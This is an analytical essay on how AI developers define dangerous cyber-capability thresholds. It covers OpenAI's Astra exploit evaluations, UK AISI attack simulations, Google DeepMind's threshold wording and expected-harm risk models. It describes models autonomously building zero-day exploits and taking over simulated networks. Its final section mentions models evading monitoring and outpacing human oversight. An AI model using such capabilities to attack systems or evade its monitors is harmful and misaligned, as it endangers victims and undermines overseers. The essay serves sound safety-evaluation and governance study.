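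ExploitBench is weak evidence that a model can find unknown flaws, because the model is told where the flaw is. Astra's perfect score may also reflect memory of published flaws. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built an internal test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved code execution much more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-day flaws that were not part of the test. These two are better evidence that Astra meets the threshold than the perfect score is, since they could not have been in its training data.

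Other tests covered a wider range of software. ExploitGym contains 869 challenges, including 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, and Sandbox Bench tests whether it can exploit software inspired by OpenAI's internal systems. Irregular, a security company, ran its own tests. The table gives the results where OpenAI states figures for both models.

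| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Analyse 262 programs without source code, with four attempts at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 pieces of software, nearly all with previously unknown flaws | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

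For most of Astra's biology tests, the system card gives the score that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but it gives no such score for the cyber tests. The cyber results show that Astra was much better than its predecessor, but not which score would have persuaded OpenAI that Astra was still only High.

#### The browser and the operating system

OpenAI's own experts supervised the tests that correspond most closely to the threshold. They told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, further copies of a model that work on parts of a task. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or influence the direction of the research.

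In the browser test, Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit, and it succeeded against the public release after another 12 hours. In the other test, it found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and, within 12 hours, used one of them to give an ordinary user full control.

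This is strong evidence that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for hardened software. It is slightly less certain that Astra did so "without human intervention" in the browser test, because people noticed that the first target was too weak and told Astra to try a harder one. Astra still had to work out how to exploit the harder target, so OpenAI could reasonably regard this as setting a second task rather than helping with the first. The operating-system test doesn't raise this problem.

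Irregular's results are more mixed. Astra's successes in those tests included zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which makes "many" more plausible. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's if "fully hardened" means more than "hardened", but the system card doesn't define either term or describe the targets in enough detail to compare them.

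OpenAI withheld the product names, detailed configurations and workings of the exploits because some systems might still be vulnerable. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how hardened or critical the targets were. The company says it carried out "several" expert-supervised evaluations but describes only two, so it is unclear whether the others failed or were similar. The published evidence gives good support to the claims that the exploits worked and that the model acted on its own. The claim that the systems were numerous and critical enough depends more on OpenAI's judgement.

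### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured something closer to the attack route with The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A model must complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an evaluation in which each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The steps form nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a score.

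Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack. In April 2026 it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also reached the final milestone in its best attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A later version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to solve another simulation, of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

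The Last Ones shows that a model can sustain a long attack, but its network was not a hardened target. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the network had no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network. For similar reasons, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders.

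AISI's later simulation, Zero Energy, comes much closer. It represents a company that does sensitive research, and AISI did not plant a route through its defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists among its defences encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. AISI expected the simulation to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

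These results independently support OpenAI's rating, because the model OpenAI had rated Critical succeeded every time and the one it had rated High always failed. AISI told the models only what to achieve. The models ran experiments and devised techniques of a kind AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations, which is relevant to whether their strategies were novel.

It is less clear whether Zero Energy was a hardened target. AISI had to turn off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and no security team was there to notice an attack and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does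 not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also says that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy could therefore be hardened by the standards of an ordinary company but not by those of a bank or a military network.

### Is a result easier to reproduce without a human user?

One argument for leaving people out of a threshold is that they make test results less consistent. The results of a study of novices depend on who takes part, what they already know and how hard they try. When a model is tested alone, the tester can restart it from exactly the same position as often as needed, and a computer can check whether the attack worked. Another laboratory using the same model and simulation should then get much the same result.

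Zero Energy fits this argument well. If a model succeeds in all of 12 independent runs, its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Few studies with human participants produce such a clear result from 12 attempts.

Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones are much less consistent. It succeeded in only three of ten runs with the same tools and network, because the model can take a different path on every run. If *p* is the chance of success on one run, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 30%, a single run would usually fail, but the chance of at least one success would be 83% in five runs and 97% in ten. Even if a model failed all ten runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

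Such variation is still easier to deal with than variation between people, because running a model again costs less than recruiting another group of novices. The bigger obstacle to reproducing OpenAI's results is that zero-day tests don't last. Once a browser's makers fix a flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, and later models may be trained on descriptions of it. Another laboratory can keep an old copy of the browser, but a new model that exploits the copy may only be using those descriptions. ExploitBench already seems to have this problem. Outsiders also can't repeat the browser test because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which browser and configuration it used.

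SEC-Bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in browser software. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grading program couldn't identify the cause of a crash accurately enough, so it added a second AI system to audit the results. A laboratory that used the public program alone could get different scores for the same work.

Removing the user therefore makes a result more reproducible if the tester publishes the set-up, runs the model enough times and uses targets that others can obtain. The strongest evidence about Astra meets the last condition least well, because a test on real hardened software uses flaws that should be fixed as soon as possible.

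### The tester's budget as an unstated attacker

Another argument is that these tests still involve an actor, because somebody has to decide which tools the model gets, how long it can run and how many attempts it has. These choices have much the same effect as an attacker's resources, even though the threshold doesn't mention them.

On Zero Energy, tighter limits on time or tokens would have made the models look much less capable than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time. With a limit of 50 million tokens, which AISI used in some shorter tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would also have failed at least half the time, unless it had adapted to the smaller budget.

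Testers supply other resources besides time and tokens. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of its targets, which anyone can get for open-source software but an attacker may not have for a company's private systems. The accidental access in Zero Energy put the models in the position of an intruder already partly inside. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the results apply directly only to someone who could remove or get around those safeguards. Someone who lacked any of these advantages might do less well with the same model.

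Counting the best of several attempts is fair for exploit development, because someone developing a browser exploit can fail a hundred times on a private copy without the browser's makers noticing. In an attack on a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the operation, so the chance of success on a single run is more informative than whether the model ever succeeds. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular reports that Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

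OpenAI partly acknowledges this implied attacker in its rule that tests should approximate what an imagined adversary could extract, but it doesn't specify the adversary's resources in either the Critical threshold or the risk listed beside it. In the system card's section on safeguards, OpenAI says it considers both well-resourced actors and smaller operations, whose budgets could be very different. Testers who gave a model an intelligence agency's resources would learn little about what a small criminal group could do, and if they used the criminal group's budget, they might not find out what the agency could achieve.

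This rule also conflicts with the threshold's own wording, which requires the model to work without human intervention. A well-resourced attacker would probably have human experts direct the model, suggest promising places to look and steer it away from dead ends. OpenAI says that most research of this kind with AI agents now works that way, but it deliberately prohibited such help in its tests of Astra to match the threshold. A test therefore can't fully follow the threshold while imitating the most capable attacker. AISI likewise says that a human directing the models might have improved their results in Zero Energy, and it did not measure how much the models could help an attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the same concern about the High threshold, arguing that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

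None of this undermines a successful test. If Astra builds a working exploit for a hardened browser in 41 hours, it has that capability regardless of who pays for the computing time. The undisclosed budget matters much more when a model fails, because the failure shows only that it couldn't succeed with those resources. OpenAI accepts this when it treats test results as a lower bound on capability. According to the same commentary, however, the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, and a safety buffer should be added to allow for better methods. OpenAI's governance framework, published later, mentions "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size.

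Even a success should count only if the model achieved it within some limit on resources. The threshold's wording doesn't specify this limit, so the tester has to set one. With enough attempts, a much weaker model might eventually find a flaw in almost anything, and a threshold that counted this would no longer distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

Testers can show how the choice of budget affects the result, without naming an attacker, by reporting success at several budgets. OpenAI reports the share of ExploitGym challenges solved at different amounts of output, and AISI has plotted progress through The Last Ones in a similar way. For the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI gives the hours and the maximum number of subagents, but not how Astra would have done with fewer of either. Those tests are the best evidence that Astra meets the threshold, but they don't show how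 few resources an attacker would need for the model to succeed.

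## Can attack costs or expected harm be measured without saying who attacks?

Testers who limit a model's time and attempts are also choosing, at least roughly, what kind of attacker to imitate. A developer makes a similar choice when it defines danger by the cost of an attack or the harm that would follow, since costs vary by attacker and some can't afford to attack at all. Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold named an amateur, and the company has since used both cost and harm to define its cyber thresholds.

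### How the amateur left Google's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contained two cyber thresholds, one about helping an amateur and one about automating attacks. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) reworded both, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025) replaced them with a single threshold. The table lists each wording alongside the people Google mentions when explaining the threshold.

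| Version | What a model must do | People in Google's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, enablement | Enable "an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | Amateurs |
| 1.0, autonomy | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security | Individuals with limited expertise |
| 2.0, uplift | Assist with high-impact attacks, cutting overall costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | "Fairly well-resourced threat actors" |
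| 2.0, autonomy | "Drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on organisations with limited security | Individuals with limited expertise |
| 3.0 and 3.1, uplift | Provide enough uplift with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Well-resourced state actors |

In 2024, Google reasoned that severe attacks on important targets took a lot of expertise and effort, and that models were becoming good enough at programming and using tools to help amateurs with the difficult steps. It mentioned cost only in its reasoning for the autonomy threshold, which was that people with little expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, but automation would make such attacks much cheaper and allow them at scale. In version 2.0, Google moved cost into the wording of both thresholds.

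The new uplift threshold also reflected a different threat model, in which fairly well-resourced attackers might strike critical businesses, governments and infrastructure more often if each attack took fewer resources. A model could cause this without helping amateurs, for instance by saving an experienced team nine-tenths of its work. Google DeepMind says it had updated its threat models since version 1.0, but it does not explain beside the threshold why it removed the reference to an amateur.

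Google also cautioned in version 2.0 that it was "not clear to what extent" its thresholds would translate into real-world harm. Version 3.0 made harm part of the threshold, which in principle addresses that uncertainty. But the change also removed the only number in the cyber thresholds, and Google does not state how much expected harm counts as severe. Google also dropped the separate autonomy threshold, so a model that automates attacks on poorly defended organisations now meets a threshold only if the attacks count as high-impact and the added harm is large enough.

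Google DeepMind kept this wording in version 3.1 but raised the security level it recommends. It introduced a Tracked level for significant harm from CBRN weapons, but not for cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, and says Google could better justify its choice of thresholds.

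"Additional" harm has to be measured against a baseline, and Google uses two. It decides whether a model reaches the threshold by comparing a world with the model to one without generative AI. When deciding whether it may release a model that has reached the threshold, it also considers what other public models can do. If similar models with few safeguards are already available, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. A model could therefore add severe harm relative to the first baseline but almost none relative to the second.

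The first comparison gets harder over time, because nobody can observe what cybercrime would look like today without generative AI. Google also doesn't specify whether defenders would lose their AI tools in that hypothetical world. If they would, the model's help to defenders should count against the harm it adds, and a model that helped attackers and defenders equally might add no harm.

### Putting a price on an attack

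A month after version 2.0 appeared, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to estimate how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare skills. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

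To choose attacks for the basket, the researchers examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on past incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then used a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software or message), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (communicating with the compromised machines), and actions on objectives, such as stealing data.

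Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for an attacker. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware attack and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each stage, an expert estimated the direct expenses, such as hardware, and how many days of work a cyber expert of median skill at Google would need without AI tools. The researchers converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of an attack's total resources.

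| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

These figures are rough. Six of the attacks had only one initial estimate and the other seven had two, though a second expert commented on or compared every one. A single case can also dominate an average. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the last stage drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

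Judging by these shares, Google's order-of-magnitude threshold was demanding. If a model made weaponisation free but changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about 36% less. Even if it also made reconnaissance and the final actions free, the total would fall less than fourfold. A model that was extraordinarily good only at writing exploits could fall far short of the threshold, because a tenfold cut requires saving labour or expense at almost every stage.

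#### From test results to costs

The researchers then matched the bottlenecks with tests. They propose measuring cost reduction by how long the model takes compared with a human, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat a task against many targets. They would combine these measures into a "cost differential score" for each model.

In a first trial, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a security company. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges, but only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Most cyber tests focus on exploitation, so the researchers argue that evaluators may be overlooking stages where AI already helps.

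The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Models have improved so much since then that this result is mainly of historical interest, but the trial also exposed a gap in the method. Rodriguez and colleagues report success rates and chart where costs might fall, but they don't give the total cost of any attack with and without the model. A 40% success rate does not imply a 40% saving. The saving could be much smaller if a person has to check the model's work and redo the failures, or much larger if the model can retry cheaply until it succeeds.

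*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) connects the method to Google's updated framework and the concern there that cheaper attacks could happen at greater scale. But neither publication shows how to calculate whether a model had met the order-of-magnitude threshold, which Google replaced in September 2025.

#### Whose wages?

The imaginary expert at Google is a standard for measuring cost, not a threat actor, so a threshold based on this method would still name no actor. The choice of expert still affects the result. In an invented example, an attack takes 100 days of skilled work and $10,000 in servers and other expenses, and a model reduces the work to five days. A salary of $500,000 comes to about $2,000 per working day. At that rate, the attack's cost falls from $210,000 to $20,000, slightly more than tenfold.

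An attacker who pays skilled workers $200 a day would see the cost fall from $30,000 to $11,000, which is less than threefold. The model saves 95 days in both cases. It would meet the threshold in version 2.0 if the tester used Google's wages but fall far short at $200 a day, because expenses that AI can't reduce make up a larger share of the cheaper attack's cost.

The comparison may not work for an amateur who could not have carried out the attack alone at any price, because there is no original cost to divide by unless the tester counts the price of hiring an expert. The method also leaves out risks that differ between attackers, such as arrest. A criminal in a country that never extradites hackers is much less likely to be arrested for the same attack than one who lives in the victim's country.

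### From cost to expected harm

Cheaper attacks cause more harm only if people respond by attacking more often, more successfully or more destructively. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, expresses risk as the frequency of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the size of the resulting harm. It divides frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. With several groups of attackers, the expected yearly harm is

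*E* = Σ (*N* × *r* × *p* × *H*)

where *N* is the number of attackers in a group, *r* is how many attempts each makes in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm per success. The Σ means that the products for all the groups are added together. A model's additional expected harm is the value of *E* with the model minus its value without it.

To illustrate the formula, suppose 10,000 potential attackers have $5,000 each to spend, 500 have $100,000 each, and 20 have $5 million each. Everyone who can afford an attack makes one attempt a year, with a 5% chance of causing $50 million in harm. Each person who can afford an attack therefore adds $2.5 million to the expected annual harm.

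| Cost of one attack | Attempts before and after | Expected yearly harm before | Expected yearly harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from $400,000 to $40,000 | 20, then 520 | $50 million | $1.3 billion |
| Falls from $4 million to $400,000 | 20, then 20 | $50 million | $50 million |
| The same fall, but the richest group spends its whole budget | 20, then 240 | $50 million | $600 million |

Both price drops are tenfold. The first lets 500 more attackers afford the attack. The second adds none, because the richest group could already afford it and the others still can't. That drop matters only if the 20 richest attackers spend what they save on more attacks. Each has $5 million, enough for one attempt at the old price or 12 at the new one.

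Google's successive thresholds would give different results for these cases. If the 10,000 poorest attackers stand for amateurs, a threshold that named amateurs would not be met in any row of the table, even the one in which harm rises by $1.25 billion. An order-of-magnitude threshold would be met in every row, even the one in which harm doesn't change. But it would not be met if the attack's cost fell from $110,000 to $90,000, because that is a saving of only 18%, although the fall would bring in the same 500 attackers and raise expected harm to the same $1.3 billion.

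A threshold based on expected harm would separate the cases correctly if the developer knew how many attackers there were, what their budgets were, and how they would spend any savings. How they spend savings can matter as much as the price of an attack. If the richest group spent its whole budget in the first row too, harm would rise from $600 million to $7.5 billion.

A reader commenting on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* similarly asked whether the number of attacks would "skyrocket" once an attack became very profitable, and suggested that asking experts directly about total damage might be more informative than multiplying separate estimates. The example has such jumps at $100,000 and $5,000. The formula can represent them only if *N* and *r* change with the price. A developer who estimated all four factors once and then adjusted only the chance of success would miss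 them.

#### How much harm is severe?

The increase in the first row is $1.25 billion a year. This exceeds the $1 billion that California and New York use to define catastrophe, if that figure can apply to a yearly total. It is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google gives no figure, so the increase might or might not meet its threshold.

The words "at severe scale" are also ambiguous. In the example, 520 attempts produce 26 successes on average, each causing $50 million in harm. One attack a year certain to cause $1.3 billion in harm would have the same expected harm, as would a 1% chance of a $130 billion disaster. Google might mean that the total harm must be severe, or that the model must make individual severe events more likely. The 26 smaller attacks would count only under the first reading.

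SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that rare catastrophes may contribute much of the expected harm and that experts find them hard to estimate by intuition. It suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount to an expected value.

### The attackers in the risk models

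Murray and colleagues apply the formula to nine kinds of attack, each with a named type of attacker. They take the types from a scale of operational capacity that runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states.

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | Overwhelming a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
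| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
| OC5 | Espionage |

The researchers left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, which is almost exactly the case that Google's 2024 threshold described. They explain the difficulty with a similar example, an unskilled hacker who targets uranium processing. Such attacks don't currently happen, so both *N* and *r* are zero without AI. Multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, and there is no other starting point in the historical data. Testers could at least look for this new danger if a threshold named the amateur, whereas the risk model is better suited to attacks that already occur.

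GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also starts with a particular attacker. It divides the risk from these programs, which spread between computers without any action by users, into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the damage. According to the paper, if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop the powerful exploits these worms need, the added damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Willingness should be estimated separately from capability because many people who could release a destructive worm would gain nothing by it.

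An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), is narrower still. It describes a cybercrime group that sends targeted phishing messages to gain access to a large American company in the S&P 500. The scenario has six components: the number of groups, their yearly attempts, three steps that must succeed, and the damage. The researchers asked experts to estimate the probability of only one of the three steps.

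### How experts supply the numbers

Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor assuming attackers get no significant benefit from AI. They use police and government data, security company reports, and case studies. A cybersecurity expert reviews each scenario. They then ask how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

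The tasks come from two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which the researchers rank by how long the fastest human team needed. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. An expert might have to estimate how many criminal groups would attempt ransomware attacks if a model could solve a certain BountyBench task. No data connects the two, so the estimate depends on the expert's judgement.

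The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the step before. An attack with five necessary steps, each with a 55% chance, succeeds about 5% of the time, as in the invented example. If a model raised each chance to 65%, the attack would succeed about 12% of the time. Modest help at every step can therefore more than double *p*, even if no single test result looks alarming.

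Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached estimated these changes for ransomware attacks on small firms. For every factor, each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasoning and revised their estimates. This is a form of the Delphi method, which aims to combine independent judgements without letting the most forceful person decide. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty would have required 50 estimates per expert, but the researchers skipped factors that were already very likely to succeed.

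Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time. The researchers instead asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists, and had one human expert look for implausible results. They fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and drew many random combinations of values from these distributions to get a range for total harm.

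The best models of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, where the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. The researchers suspect that the simulation itself caused part of this decrease, because it tended to replace lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the averages. Expected harm was much higher for a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task, which is probably a closer guide to the models of late 2026.

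These results give some support to thresholds that don't single out one attacker. Existing models raised the risk most for phishing by amateurs, but the researchers otherwise found no clear relation between attackers' skill and how much AI raised the risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because the simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure would limit it. The richest group in the invented example might therefore leave much of its budget unspent.

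The same research offers less support for the idea that AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but added few targeting large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large sites than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less. These findings rest mainly on simulated experts, so they are suggestive at best.

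### How wide is the uncertainty?

The ransomware scenario, which both the human and the simulated experts assessed, gives the best indication. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. The simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, by as much as 70%. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher, in some cases more than ten times as high.

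The human experts also disagreed with one another, particularly about quantities such as the number of attackers, which have no upper limit, unlike probabilities. They disagreed more about these quantities for more capable models, with which they had no experience. The average of their estimates for total harm was above the middle half of those estimates, so a few very high values accounted for much of the expected harm.

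Some individual estimates were also odd. One expert gave a figure a third of the starting value, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some experts widened their ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one might hope, but others hardly did. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and recommend them mainly for comparing risks and finding disagreements.

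Errors of this size matter most near the threshold. If the $1.25 billion increase in the invented example could be ten times too high or too low, the true value might be anywhere from $125 million to $12.5 billion. A developer who set the limit at $1 billion could not say with confidence which side the model was on.

Google's threshold would be difficult to check even in hindsight, unlike the claim that a model produced a working exploit. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the data is too incomplete for anyone to directly detect small increases in damage caused by AI. Many victims don't report attacks, definitions of cybercrime change, and no single source measures all the damage. Even an estimate made after the fact would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

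Expert surveys can also go out of date quickly. GovAI ran its pilot survey on worms in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, the model that completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Estimates of what attackers could do with a hypothetical model may still be accurate after such a release, but estimates of how soon they would have that model probably won't be.

Estimates of expected harm can also be wrong because of what defenders do. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities, as if it had no effective safeguards, and they leave out improvements in defence. They justify leaving these out by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Google, by contrast, has repeatedly cited better automated defence as a reason not to recommend stronger security for models with dangerous cyber capabilities. If new defences halved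 the chance of success in the invented example, the first fall in cost would raise expected harm to $650 million instead of $1.3 billion.

### Has the attacker only moved?

One could object that a threshold based on expected harm still depends on assumptions about attackers, even if it names none. To estimate that harm, the developer has to decide how many attackers exist, what they can afford and what they want. SaferAI's and GovAI's models support this objection, since each begins by describing an attacker. Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk areas, including cyberattacks. Those scenarios presumably involve attackers, but the framework doesn't describe them.

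Moving the attacker from the threshold's wording to the developer's assumptions makes the threshold less transparent. When Google's threshold named an amateur, outsiders could disagree about who counted as one, but they knew it concerned people with little skill. Under the present wording, two developers could run the same tests on the same model, assume different populations of attackers, and reach opposite conclusions. Outsiders would not know why unless the developers published their assumptions.

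The reply is that a sum over all attackers includes harm that a threshold about one group would leave out. In the invented example, a threshold about amateurs would not count the 500 attackers in the middle group, and one about the middle group would not count the extra attacks by the richest. A developer could write a separate threshold for each group, but might then miss several moderate increases. If three groups each added $400 million in expected harm and the limit for each was $1 billion, none of the thresholds would be reached, although the total would be $1.2 billion.

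The reply is convincing about what a threshold should cover, but it doesn't remove the need to describe attackers. A sum can include every group only if somebody has listed the groups, and making that list involves choices, as the SaferAI models show. Attacks that have never happened are the easiest to leave out, and these include some of the cases for which Google originally named the amateur.

A developer that names the attackers in its estimate, rather than in its threshold, can revise the assumed number of criminal groups or their budgets as evidence arrives, without rewriting the policy. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds, and SaferAI uses them. These are diagrams that show how each factor depends on others and give a probability for every link, so a critic can change one assumption and see how the total changes.

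A developer may not always need to settle who the attackers are. It could calculate the additional harm for several plausible populations of attackers, from a few rich states to thousands of poor criminals. If the results were all well above the limit or all well below it, the choice of population would not affect the decision. Because estimates can differ tenfold, this would work only for models far from the threshold. For models closer to it, the decision would depend on assumptions about attackers that Google's framework does not disclose.

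## Why do thresholds for automated AI research name no attacker?

Automated AI research may involve no attacker, unlike cyberattacks, where a developer's assumptions about attackers can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. The people using the model are normally the developer's own researchers doing their jobs, and the danger comes from what they might build before anyone is ready for it.

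### How faster research could lead to harm

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it took self-improvement out of the broader Model Autonomy category and began tracking it separately. It saw a distinct risk in a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", which would have consequences that are hard to predict and might outpace OpenAI's oversight.

The problem is timing. OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. It gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, so a generation then took about 20 weeks. If a safety team needs six months to build the tests and safeguards for a new danger, the company would produce one new generation in that time at the 2024 pace, but six at five times that pace. At the faster pace, the safeguards would be ready for a model that the company had long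 since replaced.

Accelerated AI research could lead to several kinds of harm. A new model might help someone design a pathogen before the developer had a filter for such requests, or it might have learned to evade monitoring that worked on earlier models. A thief who copied the model's weights could use them to build a more powerful one. Google worries more generally that research capabilities could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". A threshold that named only the person designing a pathogen would miss the other cases.

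In September 2026, OpenAI described how people might lose control without any malicious user. As AI did more of the research, people might struggle to monitor or direct it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. OpenAI said a fully autonomous version of this "is not happening today".

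One of Anthropic's precautions also shows that the concern is the process, whoever carries it out. The company will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The wait applies even to Anthropic's own trusted staff.

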